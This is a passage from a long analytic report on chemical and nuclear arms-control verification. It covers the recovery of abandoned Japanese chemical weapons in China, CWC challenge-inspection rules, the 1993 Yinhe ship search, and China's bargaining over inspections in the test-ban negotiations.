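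Each government accuses the other of withholding information about where the weapons are. China says that Japan has never provided full and accurate details of the burial sites. A former head of the Japanese disposal office told the panel that China probably has the information, and that it gave him little when he asked. Both complaints may be justified. The Japanese army chose the original hiding places, but Chinese authorities moved and reburied many of the munitions and should have better records of where they put them.

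### Who works at the sites

Recovery usually starts with a Chinese report. In July 2006, for example, builders found munitions in a commercial area of Suihua, in the northeast. China notified Japan three days later, and Japanese investigators arrived nine days after that (Japanese Cabinet Office, *Emergency recovery operation in Suihua City, Heilongjiang Province*). They identified the munitions from the outside and packed them in protective containers. Normally Japan's foreign ministry confirms that a find is Japanese, and the Cabinet Office then takes over the excavation.

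An office in China's foreign ministry handles the abandoned weapons and hires Chinese contractors at Japan's expense. Chinese workers do much of the digging, and in Yichun they brought in 32 amphibious excavators from around the country. They sometimes work when no Japanese staff are present, which makes it a little harder for Japan to verify the work it pays for. Japanese staff count workers on site and check daily reports and photographs before paying, but a panel member who reviewed the contracts wanted closer checks on work done after the staff leave.

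The role of Chinese troops is less clear. Japan's prime minister asked in early 1997 for the Chinese army's help in destroying the weapons, according to Deng and Evans. The 2026 panel minutes refer to Chinese officials, workers and contractors but do not mention soldiers.

OPCW inspectors visit the recovery operations and the destruction plants. Abandoned weapons accounted for 107 of China's 467 inspections by the end of 2016, and the number had grown to 146 by April 2023, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

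The number of inspections of these abandoned weapons may have reached about 190 by the end of 2024. China's State Council Information Office gave a total of 701 inspections of all kinds by that date. Subtracting the 508 civilian industrial inspections leaves 193, though a few of those may have been visits to China's military laboratory.

China also invites foreign diplomats to visit. The OPCW's Director-General, the chair of its Executive Council and envoys from 12 other countries toured three sites in Jilin between 31 August and 5 September 2026 (Global Times' *OPCW's visit to China offers an objective view* (2026)). It was the seventh such visit since 2013. The group stopped in Hunchun, on the borders with Russia and North Korea, where one might expect a government to keep foreign officials away.

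### How much China controls

China strongly influences where inspections take place, because its reports lead Japan to most of the weapons. Japan cannot search the countryside on its own, and OPCW inspectors go to places that the two governments have declared or where they are working. Short notice matters little at these sites, because nobody could quickly empty a pit containing tens of thousands of corroded shells, and the governments plan destruction work months ahead.

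China has no right under the CWC to refuse these inspections, and little reason to do so. It has more power over the destruction work, which needs its consent and must follow its laws. On-site inspections of the abandoned weapons stopped during the pandemic and resumed only in April 2023, although the OPCW carried out one inspection online in October 2022.

Outsiders learn a great deal about the weapons because Japanese specialists identify and count the shells and the OPCW verifies their destruction. Japan has also run a pilot project with destruction waste from Nanjing to test export procedures, and plans to send waste from Wuhan and Taiyuan to Germany.

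Japan publishes the number of items recovered and destroyed each year, and both governments report to the OPCW, so China does not control the data alone. Either government can still withhold its records of burial sites.

### Why the case says little about China's own secrets

For more than 25 years, China has let Japanese officials and engineers work on its territory, sometimes near sensitive borders, and has repeatedly brought in international inspectors to watch. The work has continued even though relations with Japan have deteriorated sharply since November 2025. A general aversion to foreign inspectors therefore cannot explain why China resists other kinds of inspection.

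But these inspections carry almost no risk for Beijing. Japan's obligation grows if inspectors find more shells, and Japan takes the blame if the work runs late. China gets cleaner land at Japan's expense and a regular chance to raise Japan's wartime conduct before an international audience. One member of the Japanese panel suggested, admittedly cynically, that the project continues despite bad relations because only China now benefits from it.

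Access to disposal sites also does not extend to nearby military sites. In September 2010 Chinese authorities detained four employees of Fujita, a Japanese construction company, who were in Shijiazhuang to prepare a bid for disposal work. AsiaNews (2010) reported that authorities suspected them of filming in a restricted military zone. Japan was holding a Chinese trawler captain at the time, so the detentions may have been retaliation. China released three of the four by the end of the month, according to the New York Times' *China Reportedly Releases 3 Japanese* (2010). Japan began destroying weapons in Shijiazhuang two years later.

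China wants more verification of Japan's work, but it does not want a more powerful OPCW in general. When Shen called for this verification, he also argued in the same speech that the OPCW had exceeded the treaty by setting up a team to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. At Haerbaling, both sides already agree that Japan is responsible, and the inspectors have no reason to look at anything the Chinese military wants to hide.

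## Challenge inspections and the search of the ship Yinhe

The CWC allows challenge inspections of places that a government would rather hide, even military bases. The host has no right to refuse one. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirmed in July 2025 that no government had ever requested one, and no request had become public by late November 2026.

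China has never had to honour its duty to admit a challenge inspection team. The evidence on how it might behave comes from its statements and from one search outside the treaty. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. American and Saudi officials searched the ship and found none.

### How a challenge inspection would work

Only a member state can request an inspection under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW (2025) has reminded its members that its staff cannot open an investigation on their own initiative.

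A government that suspects a violation can first ask for an explanation, either directly or through the 41-member Executive Council. The accused state has 10 days to answer. If the answer is inadequate, the Council can have experts examine the evidence, and after 60 days the accuser can ask for a special conference of all members. The treaty encourages governments to talk first but does not require it, so the accuser can request an inspection immediately.

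The request must name the country, the point of entry, the suspected violation and the information behind the suspicion. The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all Council members, so China would need 31 of the 41 to block an inspection of its territory. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

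The inspection team may not include nationals of the accusing country or the host country. The accuser can propose an observer, and the host can refuse, but the final report will record the refusal.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of the Verification Annex, sets the timetable for inspecting a site that the host country has never declared.

| Deadline | Step |
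|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the team lands | The OPCW gives the host the request and the exact location |
| 12 hours after landing | The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 hours after landing | The host accepts the boundary the accuser has drawn or proposes a wider one |
| 36 hours after landing | The team reaches the boundary and starts watching the exits |
| 108 hours after landing | The host lets the team inside |
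| 84 hours after access begins | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

A host given the minimum notice of a challenge inspection could keep inspectors out of an undeclared site for five days after receiving that notice, if it used all the time available. A declared Schedule 3 plant gets the same five days' notice before a routine visit. In a challenge inspection, declared plants would have much less time, because the team must reach them within 24 hours of landing and start work after a briefing of no more than three hours.

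During the wait at an undeclared site, the inspectors could photograph traffic, check departing vehicles and take samples of air, soil and waste water in a strip 50 metres wide outside the boundary. They could not search people or private cars leaving the site. Removing a production line under these conditions would be difficult, but a scientist could drive home with a hard drive or a few grams of a compound.

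Once the team is inside, managed access applies. The host may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers, switch off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings instead of seeing them all. The host may cite national security to protect something, but not to conceal a violation.

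Britain has tested these rules at its own government sites. John Walker of the Foreign Office presented the results at an expert workshop, which Tucker (2002) describes in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Walker concluded that a host that prepares carefully can offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive. Staff could also be too helpful, as inspectors in the trials grew suspicious when they felt the hosts were leading them.

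The inspection team reports the facts it found and how much access it was given. The Executive Council then considers whether the inspected state broke the treaty and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. If the Council finds abuse, it must consider whether the requesting state should pay some of the costs.

### From "anytime, anywhere" to managed access

The United States initially proposed a much stronger version in April 1984, when Vice President George H. W. Bush presented a draft treaty in Geneva that became known for inspections "anytime, anywhere". Under the draft, members could demand a search of another country's government facilities at short notice, and the host could not refuse. The Soviet Union rejected the idea but accepted mandatory challenge inspections in August 1987.

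American officials now faced the prospect of foreign inspectors at their own secret sites, most of which had nothing to do with chemical weapons. In July 1991 the United States retreated and, with Australia, Britain and Japan, proposed that a host could keep inspectors out of a sensitive site if it offered other ways to address the suspicion.

China gave this weaker version guarded support. It accepted that the treaty needed challenge inspections but worried that powerful states would misuse them. In February 1992, Hu listed challenge inspections first among the major questions that negotiators had yet to settle.

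The final 1992 compromise restored the host's duty to let inspectors into the site. In exchange, hosts gained up to 108 hours before they had to grant access and the right to negotiate what the inspectors would see. Governments that feared abuse obtained a Council vote to block an inspection, but the three-quarters threshold made it a weak safeguard.

The United States weakened the compromise again in its own law. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 allows the president to refuse any inspection that may threaten national security interests. It also forbids sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad. If the owner of a site does not consent to a challenge inspection, the government must obtain a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause.

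The treaty allows for the warrant rule, since it lets hosts take account of constitutional limits on searches. But under Article IX each member "shall permit" a challenge inspection, so an American president who used the power to block one would be breaking the treaty. Like China, the United States has reservations about these searches, and it has written them into law.

### The Yinhe

Washington accused the Yinhe almost four years before the CWC took effect. The two governments had no agreed procedure for resolving the dispute, so they had to improvise one while the ship was at sea.

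John Tkacik was then the State Department's lead intelligence analyst on China. According to his oral history, excerpted in van Heijst (2018), American intelligence learned in late July that the Yinhe was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Officials thought the information was "solid gold", and it went to the White House, where Tony Lake, the national security adviser, was determined to stop the ship. The Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993) identified the suspected cargo as thiodiglycol, used to make mustard gas, and thionyl chloride, used to make nerve agents.

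The CIA feared that China would get rid of the evidence if it learned of the suspicion. American diplomats therefore first asked in general terms whether Chinese law allowed the sale of such a chemical, and the foreign ministry replied that selling it to Iran would be illegal. The American ambassador named the ship only after it had left Chinese waters.

In Singapore, customs officers found the suspect container on the ship's cargo list and asked to see inside it. The captain agreed, but the containers stood so close together that nobody could open the doors. American military attachés then watched the ship during its 12 hours in port in Jakarta.

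President Jiang Zemin told members of the US Congress that the Yinhe was not carrying banned ingredients, The Independent reported. According to The Independent's *US cargo threat*, Secretary of State Warren Christopher said the United States had "reliable information" and was "determined to inspect the ship", while China accused it of acting as a "self-appointed international policeman". American warships followed the Yinhe for weeks. Several ports in the region were reluctant to admit the ship, and it was stuck in the Gulf for at least two weeks.

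China first refused an inspection, arguing that the Yinhe was sovereign and that China's word should be enough. It later offered a check in Dubai, and finally agreed to a search at the Saudi port of Dammam. Saudi Arabia acted as a neutral third party, an arrangement the Los Angeles Times (1993) called a "precedent-setting compromise".

Tkacik recalled that about 23 CIA staff took part, along with officials from the American embassy in Riyadh, Saudi customs officers and a large Chinese delegation. They went straight to the suspect container and found toys, ballpoint pens and other harmless goods. By his account, they then unloaded the rest of the ship and found nothing suspicious. The Los Angeles Times could not establish at the time whether the inspectors had looked into all 600 containers or only the 24 to 26 thought to be bound for Iran. China demanded an apology and compensation, but the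 United States did not provide either.

Nobody has publicly explained the mistake. Tkacik said his colleagues never worked out whether China had deliberately misled them or the information was wrong. James Lilley, a former American ambassador to Beijing, was sure it was a trap and said that "we looked like a bunch of Keystone Kops", according to the Wisconsin Project's *China Caught Selling Poison Gas Ingredients to Iran*. The article also suggested the crew might have dumped the chemicals overboard, which would have been hard with tightly packed containers and American warships close behind. A plain intelligence error is the simplest explanation, and no evidence of a trap has become public.

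The broader American suspicion of Chinese exports had more support. According to NTI, Washington imposed sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals in 1997 and four more times by 2005, after repeatedly accusing Chinese firms of selling Iran ingredients and equipment for chemical weapons. China's commerce ministry has published cases in which it stopped private companies from exporting such goods to Iran and North Korea. But Washington had chosen to make its case with a single ship, the Yinhe, which was not carrying the suspected chemicals.

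Tkacik called the result "a propaganda coup for the Chinese". He said that from then on, Chinese officials responded to American intelligence about weapons exports by citing the Yinhe and saying they would no longer listen. The false report gave them good reason to be sceptical of later ones, but not to dismiss them all.

The Dammam search went further than a challenge inspection would in one respect, because the accuser's intelligence officers helped conduct it. The CWC keeps the accuser's nationals off the inspection team and allows only an observer, whom the host can reject. But the Yinhe was in a foreign port, and opening its containers exposed no Chinese military site. China's consent under heavy pressure is weak evidence of whether it would admit inspectors to a weapons laboratory at home.

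The search also cleared China, which its denials had not done. An innocent government can gain from an inspection, but Beijing treated the episode mainly as proof that foreign accusations are dangerous.

### China's conditions for a challenge inspection

China's *Position Paper* (2003), written for the OPCW's first review conference, accepted challenge inspections as "an important element" of the treaty that could deter violations if properly used. But most of its passage on these inspections was about misuse. The paper said that governments that abused the right to request them should bear "political, legal and economic consequences", and that members should rely on dialogue to avoid the confrontation that a request would bring.

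Five years later, China devoted a separate paper to the subject. China's *Position Paper* (2008) made three main points.

China wanted members to make every effort, "whenever possible", to resolve their concerns through consultation before requesting an inspection. This is close to the treaty's wording, but the 2008 paper left out the treaty's provision that consultation must not affect the right to request an inspection. If consultation became compulsory in practice, a host could gain at least the 10 days it has to answer questions, on top of the five days it already has.

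China wanted members to agree in advance to penalize every case of abuse. The treaty already lets the Council consider charging the accuser for an abusive inspection, so China was asking for a penalty that was more certain and probably more severe. Neither paper defined abuse. A government might request an inspection in good faith, believing its intelligence, and find nothing, as the Americans did in Dammam. If that counted as abuse, only governments that were already certain would dare to ask, and they have less need of an inspection. Penalizing only deliberate fabrication would do much less harm, but the Council would have to prove what the accuser had believed.

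China also listed practical questions that members had not settled, including the format of the notification and the equipment inspectors may bring. A host could delay a time-limited inspection by arguing about these details at the airport. Settling them beforehand would make a challenge inspection harder to obstruct, so on this point China's request would strengthen the system. China also said it was ready to keep taking part in the OPCW's training and exercises for challenge inspections.

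The two papers do not mention the Yinhe. Their heavy focus on unfounded accusations fits what Tkacik described, but China had already worried about abuse during the negotiations, before the ship sailed, so the incident probably strengthened an existing view.

More recently, Shen's objection to the OPCW's work on who was responsible for chemical attacks extended to its new Office of Special Missions. The OPCW created this office to run all its non-routine operations, which would include a challenge inspection. Shen did not oppose that role, but a dispute over the office's legitimacy would be an awkward start to a search in China. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs complained in November 2025 that OPCW members increasingly resort to votes instead of seeking consensus.

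### American accusations against China

The State Department has long questioned whether China is complying with the CWC, but its accusations have changed a great deal, as NTI shows by tracing them through the department's annual reports. The harshest report, for 2001, concluded that China had undeclared facilities, an active research programme on offensive chemical weapons, and possibly a hidden stockpile.

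By 2005 the department no longer had enough information to say whether China's offensive research continued, though it still said that China could mobilise industry to produce chemical weapons. In 2010 it focused on the past, saying it could not confirm that China had fully declared what chemical agents it had produced, what became of them, and whether it had transferred any to another country.

The 2010 report also cited a spill of a nitrogen mustard, a Schedule 1 blister agent, at a pharmaceutical factory. Even if the chemical had existed only briefly as a step towards another product, China should have declared it. The incident could be a sign of a hidden programme, or the drug company may have misunderstood the declaration rules.

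In 2011 the US State Department withdrew its main historical complaint and accepted China's account. It assessed that China had accurately declared its past weapons programme, including the production and disposal of agents. Its March 2012 report listed no Chinese compliance issue under the CWC.

Chinese research on pharmaceutical-based agents and toxins later raised a new concern. Because of this research, the State Department could not conclude that China had fully met its obligations, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. Pharmaceutical-based agents are drugs, such as powerful anaesthetics and opioids, that can incapacitate or kill people when used as weapons. Toxins are poisons that living things produce. Hospitals and drug companies need research on both, so the research alone does not show a violation. Whether it complies with the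 treaty depends on its purpose, which outsiders can seldom observe.

Bonnie Jenkins, then the senior American arms control official, raised the subject again at an OPCW conference in November 2024, and the State Department's April 2025 compliance report recalled her remarks, according to The Washington Times (2025). That report's contents page lists China under biological weapons but not under the CWC (U.S. State Department, 2025). The omission does not clear China, because the department puts its detailed chemical findings in a separate report to Congress. That separate report must identify compliance issues for any monitored country that the government cannot certify as compliant, according to its introduction (U.S. State Department, 2024).

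China usually defends itself by citing its inspection record. Shen told the Executive Council that China had always implemented the treaty in an "exemplary way". The record is relevant to charges about declared chemical plants, but it does not resolve suspicions about research in laboratories that routine inspectors never visit.

### Why Washington has never asked

The United States has had the right to request a challenge inspection in China throughout these years. The Council vote is unlikely to have deterred it, since China would have had to persuade three-quarters of the members to block the inspection. Tucker pointed instead to political considerations, the need to protect intelligence sources and the risk of a retaliatory request.

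The workshop's fictional scenario shows why intelligence sources are a problem for a state requesting a challenge inspection. A doctor passes on a conversation with a worker at a suspect plant, an intercepted phone call reveals a shortage of ingredients, and infrared images show unusual activity at night. A real accuser would have to give the OPCW the appropriate information behind its concern, and the host would receive the request. Too much detail could expose the worker and reveal that someone is tapping the plant's phones, but a request with too little would resemble the Yinhe accusation, which rested only on Washington's word.

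China could retaliate by requesting a search of an American military laboratory. The president would then have to admit the inspectors or use the 1998 law to refuse, and refusing would break the treaty that Washington had just accused China of violating.

A challenge inspection is also poorly suited to the current suspicion. Pharmaceutical research needs only small quantities of material, its equipment looks the same whatever the purpose, and five days is more than enough time to remove evidence from a laboratory. The State Department could not reach a firm conclusion from its own intelligence. An 84-hour inspection under managed access would probably not settle the matter either, and China would present an inconclusive report as proof of its compliance.

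Washington has been reluctant to request challenge inspections in other countries as well as China, which suggests that the weaknesses of the procedure matter more than fear of Beijing. The United States (2025) told the OPCW that it had raised serious concerns about Iranian work on pharmaceutical-based agents since 2018, and it has imposed sanctions on an Iranian group and its director. But no country has sought a challenge inspection in Iran either, according to NTI's *Iran Chemical Overview*. In January 2002 John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, called such inspections a "flexible and indispensable tool", but his government did not request one.

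Governments have turned to less confrontational missions instead of challenge inspections. The OPCW has sent teams to Germany, Malaysia and Britain, among other countries, to help with cases involving toxic chemicals. These hosts wanted help, so the missions cannot replace a search that a host would rather avoid.

Long disuse has also left gaps in practical preparations. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not told the OPCW which airports or other entry points its teams could use, and 107 had given it no information on radio frequencies. Tucker noted that some officials and analysts were already warning in 2002 that challenge inspections would lose their power to deter violations if nobody ever requested one.

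## On-site inspection in the test-ban negotiations, 1994 to 1996

From January 1994 to August 1996, China negotiated the rules under which foreign inspectors could search its nuclear test site at Lop Nur, in Xinjiang, where it was still testing weapons. The talks took place at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, so China could have blocked the treaty. It accepted much less than it had asked for, but it forced one late change to the voting rule for inspections.

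The fullest account of the talks is *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), a history written for the UN's disarmament research institute. It draws on Johnson's reports from Geneva and her interviews with the Chinese and American ambassadors, Sha Zukang and Stephen Ledogar. The main Chinese account is by Zou Yunhua, a senior colonel who, according to the biographical note in Zou (1999), took part in the meetings on inspections as a member of China's delegation. Johnson had campaigned for a test ban and Zou was describing her own side's work, but their accounts are consistent on inspections. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a summary of Zou's report by Stanford's CISAC, lists possible abuse of inspections as one of two issues on which China held firm near the end. The other was its demand that every state able to test a nuclear weapon join before the treaty took effect.

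| Issue | What China wanted | What the treaty says |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and electromagnetic-pulse sensors | Include both, leave out infrasound | Leaves out both, includes 60 infrasound stations |
| Noble gas detectors | Postpone the decision | Detectors at 40 of the 80 radionuclide stations |
| National technical means | No role in triggering an inspection | Can support a request, alone or with network data |
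| Consultation before a request | Compulsory | Encouraged |
| Votes to start an inspection | 34 of 51 | 30 of 51 |
| Length of an inspection | Up to 45 days, in two phases | Up to 60 days, plus a possible 70 |

### Satellites and noble gases

China wanted the monitoring network to include satellites that all members would pay for. It also wanted about 60 ground sensors for electromagnetic pulses, the bursts of radio energy that nuclear explosions in or above the atmosphere give off. It argued that these would detect tests at high altitude and in space and make the infrasound stations unnecessary.

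Only Pakistan supported the satellites. Most delegations considered them far too expensive and expected to get satellite information from governments and companies anyway. More countries were interested in the ground sensors, but lightning also produces electromagnetic pulses, and experts doubted China's assurance that software could distinguish these from the pulses of a nuclear explosion. China eventually dropped both ideas and accepted infrasound.

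A government planning secret tests would be unlikely to ask for international satellites over its test site unless it expected other countries to refuse. The Acronym Institute's *The Treaty Provisions* explains China's proposal more simply. China accepted that satellite images were useful but did not want a few rich countries to use their own satellites against it, so it had little choice but to propose satellites that everyone owned.

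Jeffrey Lewis's 2004 dissertation, *The Minimum Means of Reprisal*, is less charitable, listing the satellite proposal among three "treaty-killing proposals" meant to prevent an early agreement. The other two were a right to peaceful nuclear explosions and a pledge by nuclear powers not to use nuclear weapons first. Chinese participants told Lewis they had instructions not to agree to a test ban before 1996. China may well have believed in the satellite proposal and also used it to delay agreement.

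Only China opposed noble gas detectors. The other experts argued that the gases could identify an underground test within about ten days. The detectors would also make it riskier to muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavern. China's experts replied that the detectors would add a lot to the cost and would detect an underground test only if they were very close to it. They suggested adding the detectors later if further research justified it.

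China was willing to let inspectors look for the gases on site, but it pointed out that one of the most useful, xenon-133, would be gone after two weeks. China's own proposed timetable allowed up to three days for consultation and then up to three weeks for considering the request and preparing the visit. A team arriving at the end of this period would have found no xenon-133, though it could still have looked for radioactive argon, which lasts longer. China conceded on the detectors in the final round of bargaining.

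### The station in Kazakhstan

In January 1996, when most delegates thought the monitoring network was settled, Russia asked for four more seismic and radionuclide stations close to the nuclear powers' test sites. It complained that its own site, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, was watched more closely than the American one in Nevada, and called for "identical transparency".

Russia's request followed a change in what the treaty would ban. In August 1995 the United States and France had backed a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. The experts had designed the network to detect explosions of about one kiloton, equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT, although they expected it to pick up many smaller ones. Russia wanted more assurance that nobody would carry out very small tests at an existing site.

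The request was aimed mainly at the United States, but China objected most strongly. It said the network already covered Lop Nur better than the average place on Earth, and that monitoring should treat all countries equally. As Johnson points out, this was a weak argument, because a country with a working test site can carry out and conceal a test much more easily than one without.

American diplomats brokered a deal by offering Russia separate confidence-building measures and then negotiating with China. The United States moved one of its planned stations from California to Nevada. A station in Kazakhstan would receive better equipment and move closer to the Chinese border and to Lop Nur. Russia dropped its request, along with a proposal to replace some radionuclide stations with three specially equipped aircraft.

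Kazakhstan was the host, so the move did not require China's explicit agreement, and China could maintain that it had accepted no special monitoring. But it also gained no control over the station, whose data goes to Vienna without passing through a Chinese office. The station's recordings later became central to the dispute over a seismic event near Lop Nur in June 2020.

### Whose evidence counts

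Negotiators argued most bitterly over whether a government could use its own intelligence to request an inspection. The United States wanted to allow any information, and pointed to Iraq, whose advanced nuclear programme international inspectors had failed to detect until 1991. China and Pakistan wanted to exclude national technical means altogether. Both said that false American intelligence had harmed them, which in China's case recalled the search of the Yinhe less than a year before the talks began.

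Sha objected that only a few countries had advanced satellites and sensors, and that those countries would decide what to reveal, when and about whom. He also argued that the draft treaty in effect ranked national intelligence above the international network. The network's data had to pass strict technical checks and every member could see them, while a government's own evidence faced no checks.

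Several countries proposed compromises. Russia would accept the kind of data the network produced, but not intercepted communications or reports from spies. France suggested giving national evidence less weight, and South Africa wanted the treaty's own organisation to evaluate it. Iran had firmly supported China, but in February 1996 it proposed letting national evidence supplement the network's. The United States rejected these compromises. Ledogar called the issue a treaty-breaker, and officials in Washington had hinted that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would otherwise tell the Senate that the treaty was unverifiable.

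Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks in 1996, largely sided with the Americans. His draft of 28 June allowed governments to use national technical means if they did so in line with generally recognised principles of international law. Russia took this condition to exclude espionage.

China's position shifted considerably in the summer of 1996. In September 1995 it had refused to let such evidence trigger an inspection. On 1 August 1996, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seventh Hundred and Forty Third Plenary Meeting* (1996), Sha said that "purely technical" means could now play a supplementary role, and he called this a major concession. He still wanted the treaty to explicitly exclude spying and specify which technical means it allowed. For example, he wanted any accusation of an underground test to include seismic data that did not look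 like an earthquake's.

China did not get that list or a lower rank for evidence that states gathered themselves. Ramaker offered some reassurance by stating for the record that verification would rest on objective information and respect states' sovereignty. The ban on spying is also easy to get around, because a government could use a spy's tip to decide where to point its satellite and then submit only the picture.

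### Consultation first

China, India, Pakistan and Israel all wanted a compulsory period of consultation before anyone could ask for an inspection. They argued that most suspicious signals would have an innocent explanation. The United States wanted inspectors to arrive quickly, before aftershocks died away and short-lived gases disappeared.

The treaty encourages members to consult before requesting an inspection but does not require it. Once a member files a request, the accused state has up to 72 hours to explain itself, and the Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of the request. China therefore secured a chance for the accused state to answer before the vote, but not the power to delay the request. Diplomats have paid far less attention to the treaty's provisions for consultation and clarification than to the monitoring network and inspections, according to Open Nuclear Network's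 *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024).

### From 34 votes to 30

Negotiators called the two ways of deciding on an inspection "red light" and "green light". Under a red-light rule, like the CWC's for challenge inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless enough Council members vote to stop it. Under a green-light rule, it goes ahead only if enough members vote in favour.

The choice of voting rule matters most when members abstain, and many governments would rather abstain than vote publicly against China or the United States. The proposals counted votes as a share of all 51 seats, not of the members who voted, so an abstention helped the accuser under a red-light rule, where votes were needed to stop an inspection, and helped the accused under a green-light rule, where votes were needed to approve one.

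| Rule | Who supported it | Votes needed | Fewest members who could prevent an inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead unless two thirds object | United States, at first | 34 to stop it | 34 |
| Simple majority approves | Ramaker; the United States reluctantly accepted it | 26 to start it | 26 |
| Fixed number approves | China, as a compromise; now in the treaty | 30 to start it | 22 |
| Two thirds approve | China's preferred rule | 34 to start it | 18 |

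Under the original American proposal, a state requesting an inspection would have needed only 18 members to support it or stay neutral, but the treaty requires 30 votes in favour.

Sha's best argument rested on the draft treaty's own voting rules, under which the Council would decide procedural matters by a simple majority and matters of substance by two thirds. He asked what would count as a matter of substance if sending inspectors into a country did not, and said that nobody had ever answered him. The United States was asking for an exception to the two-thirds rule, and even the 30-vote rule is an exception in its favour, because two thirds would require 34 votes.

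Sha's other arguments were weaker. He said that the network would detect any nuclear explosion, so honest accusers would easily find the votes, even under a four-fifths rule. That is plausible for a large test, but the signals from a very small one might be ambiguous, and the best evidence might come from American satellites. Governments could then disagree in good faith, and those with close ties to the accused would have an excuse to abstain. He also suggested that anyone who worried about winning a majority must be planning to misuse inspections, but a country with good evidence could have the same worry.

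China feared that the United States and its allies would outnumber it on the Council. The treaty gives ten seats to North America and Western Europe, seven to Eastern Europe and nine to Latin America and the Caribbean, for a total of 26, exactly a simple majority. Under Ramaker's draft, the three regions together could have approved an inspection without a vote from Africa or Asia. Under the 30-vote rule, they would need four more votes. This protection is modest, since Japan, Australia and other American partners could supply those votes. However, the three regions are unlikely to vote as a bloc, and Eastern Europe includes Russia.

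### How China reopened a closed text

Ramaker first proposed a simple majority in May 1996. The United States said it could accept this, but China said it could not. In the June talks among the five nuclear powers, Britain, France and Russia were willing to accept three fifths, but the United States refused to go above a simple majority. Ramaker kept the simple majority of 26 votes in his draft of 28 June and declared the negotiations over.

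President Jiang Zemin then wrote to President Clinton on 12 July, hoping the two governments could settle the matter before the conference resumed on 29 July, but they did not. On 1 August John Holum, the head of the American arms control agency, told the conference that the text should go to the United Nations unchanged. Sha spoke next and formally proposed 30 votes, midway between 26 and 34. He said other delegations had first suggested the number informally.

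Sha also offered an alternative in which the threshold would depend on the evidence. A request based only on data from the international network would need 26 votes, one that combined network and national data would need 30, and one based only on national data would need 34. Pakistan made the same offer that day.

The United States gave in within a week. According to Lewis, the two governments indicated on 6 August that China would accept national technical means as a basis for inspections if approving an inspection required 30 votes. News reports at the time said China also promised to win over Pakistan and to help get the treaty to the UN General Assembly.

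Ramaker listed the new number among several "procedural" changes, but it was the only substantive change to his June text. He had turned down requests from non-aligned countries to strengthen the treaty's commitment to disarmament. China succeeded because Washington believed China would otherwise refuse to sign and did not want it to follow India, which was already rejecting the treaty. That belief may have been wrong, since Chinese participants later gave Lewis different answers when he asked whether China would have signed without the change.

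### China's allies on inspections

Pakistan was China's most consistent supporter and backed it on satellites, infrasound, national intelligence and voting. India joined them in demanding compulsory consultation and a large majority to approve inspections. India then blocked the treaty at the conference because it objected to making the treaty's entry into force depend on Indian ratification. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to three.

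Israel's position is more surprising, because it quietly followed the United States on most other issues. In some ways it wanted tighter limits on inspections than China did. It wanted ten days of compulsory consultation, compared with China's three, and a two-thirds vote. It also wanted the main right to request an inspection to belong to the treaty's technical staff rather than to individual governments. Under Israel's proposal, an inspected state could have closed sensitive sites to inspectors from the start if it made every reasonable effort to show by other means that no nuclear explosion had taken place there.

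Israel feared that hostile neighbours would use inspections to get into its nuclear facility at Dimona. It was not a full member of the conference until June 1996, but it submitted several papers on inspections and proposed treaty language. It signed the treaty in the first week it was open for signature.

Other governments shared some of these concerns. Russia also favoured a two-thirds vote and wanted to protect sensitive sites, though it sided with the United States on most technical questions. Many developing countries worried that powerful states would use their intelligence selectively. Ledogar told the US Senate in 1999 that many delegations had firmly opposed giving the United States "a license to spy". American officials had also wanted to limit what inspectors could see at US facilities.

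### Fear of spying or room to cheat

China may have taken its position because it feared that better-equipped rivals would use inspections to spy on it or harass it, or because it wanted to keep open the possibility of testing in secret. Either motive could lead a government to ask for inspections that are slow and hard to start.

The order of China's concessions favours the first explanation. A government planning to cheat should care most about the instruments that could catch it. China accepted noble gas detectors and a better seismic station near Lop Nur without making either a condition of signing. It held out longest on how other governments could use their own intelligence and how many votes they would need to approve an inspection. Sha also said China would accept a new obligation to let inspectors fly over the search area.

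The sliding scale supports the same conclusion, though not conclusively. China would have accepted a simple majority for requests based on data that everyone could check. But the tests most worth hiding would be very small ones that the international network might miss and American sensors might detect. A government that wanted to carry out such tests would also prefer a higher threshold for national evidence.

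China's testing plans gave it little reason to cheat. In 1986 two senior weapons scientists, Deng Jiaxian and Yu Min, had persuaded the leadership to speed up testing because they expected a ban. In early 1994 Chinese officials said that five or six tests remained, and China then carried out six. It also opposed an American proposal to allow tiny nuclear explosions. According to Lewis, the other nuclear powers lacked the data and expertise to learn much from tests that small.

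Some of the record fits the second explanation better. Noble gas detectors reveal little about a country's other military secrets, so fear of spying cannot explain why China alone opposed them, though cost might. China also fought until nearly the end of the negotiations for a right to conduct peaceful nuclear explosions, which would have let it legally keep exploding nuclear devices. It accepted a ban only after the treaty allowed members to reconsider the question at a later conference, where any change would need consensus.

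The two motives can also overlap. An inspection of Lop Nur could expose technical details of past tests, which China could want to keep secret even if it planned no new tests. According to Lewis's interviews, the army and the foreign ministry disagreed about inspections, so China may not have had a single motive. The bargaining shows that China distrusted evidence it could not examine and accusers it could not outvote, but it does not establish that China planned to break the treaty or what its leaders wanted to do decades later.

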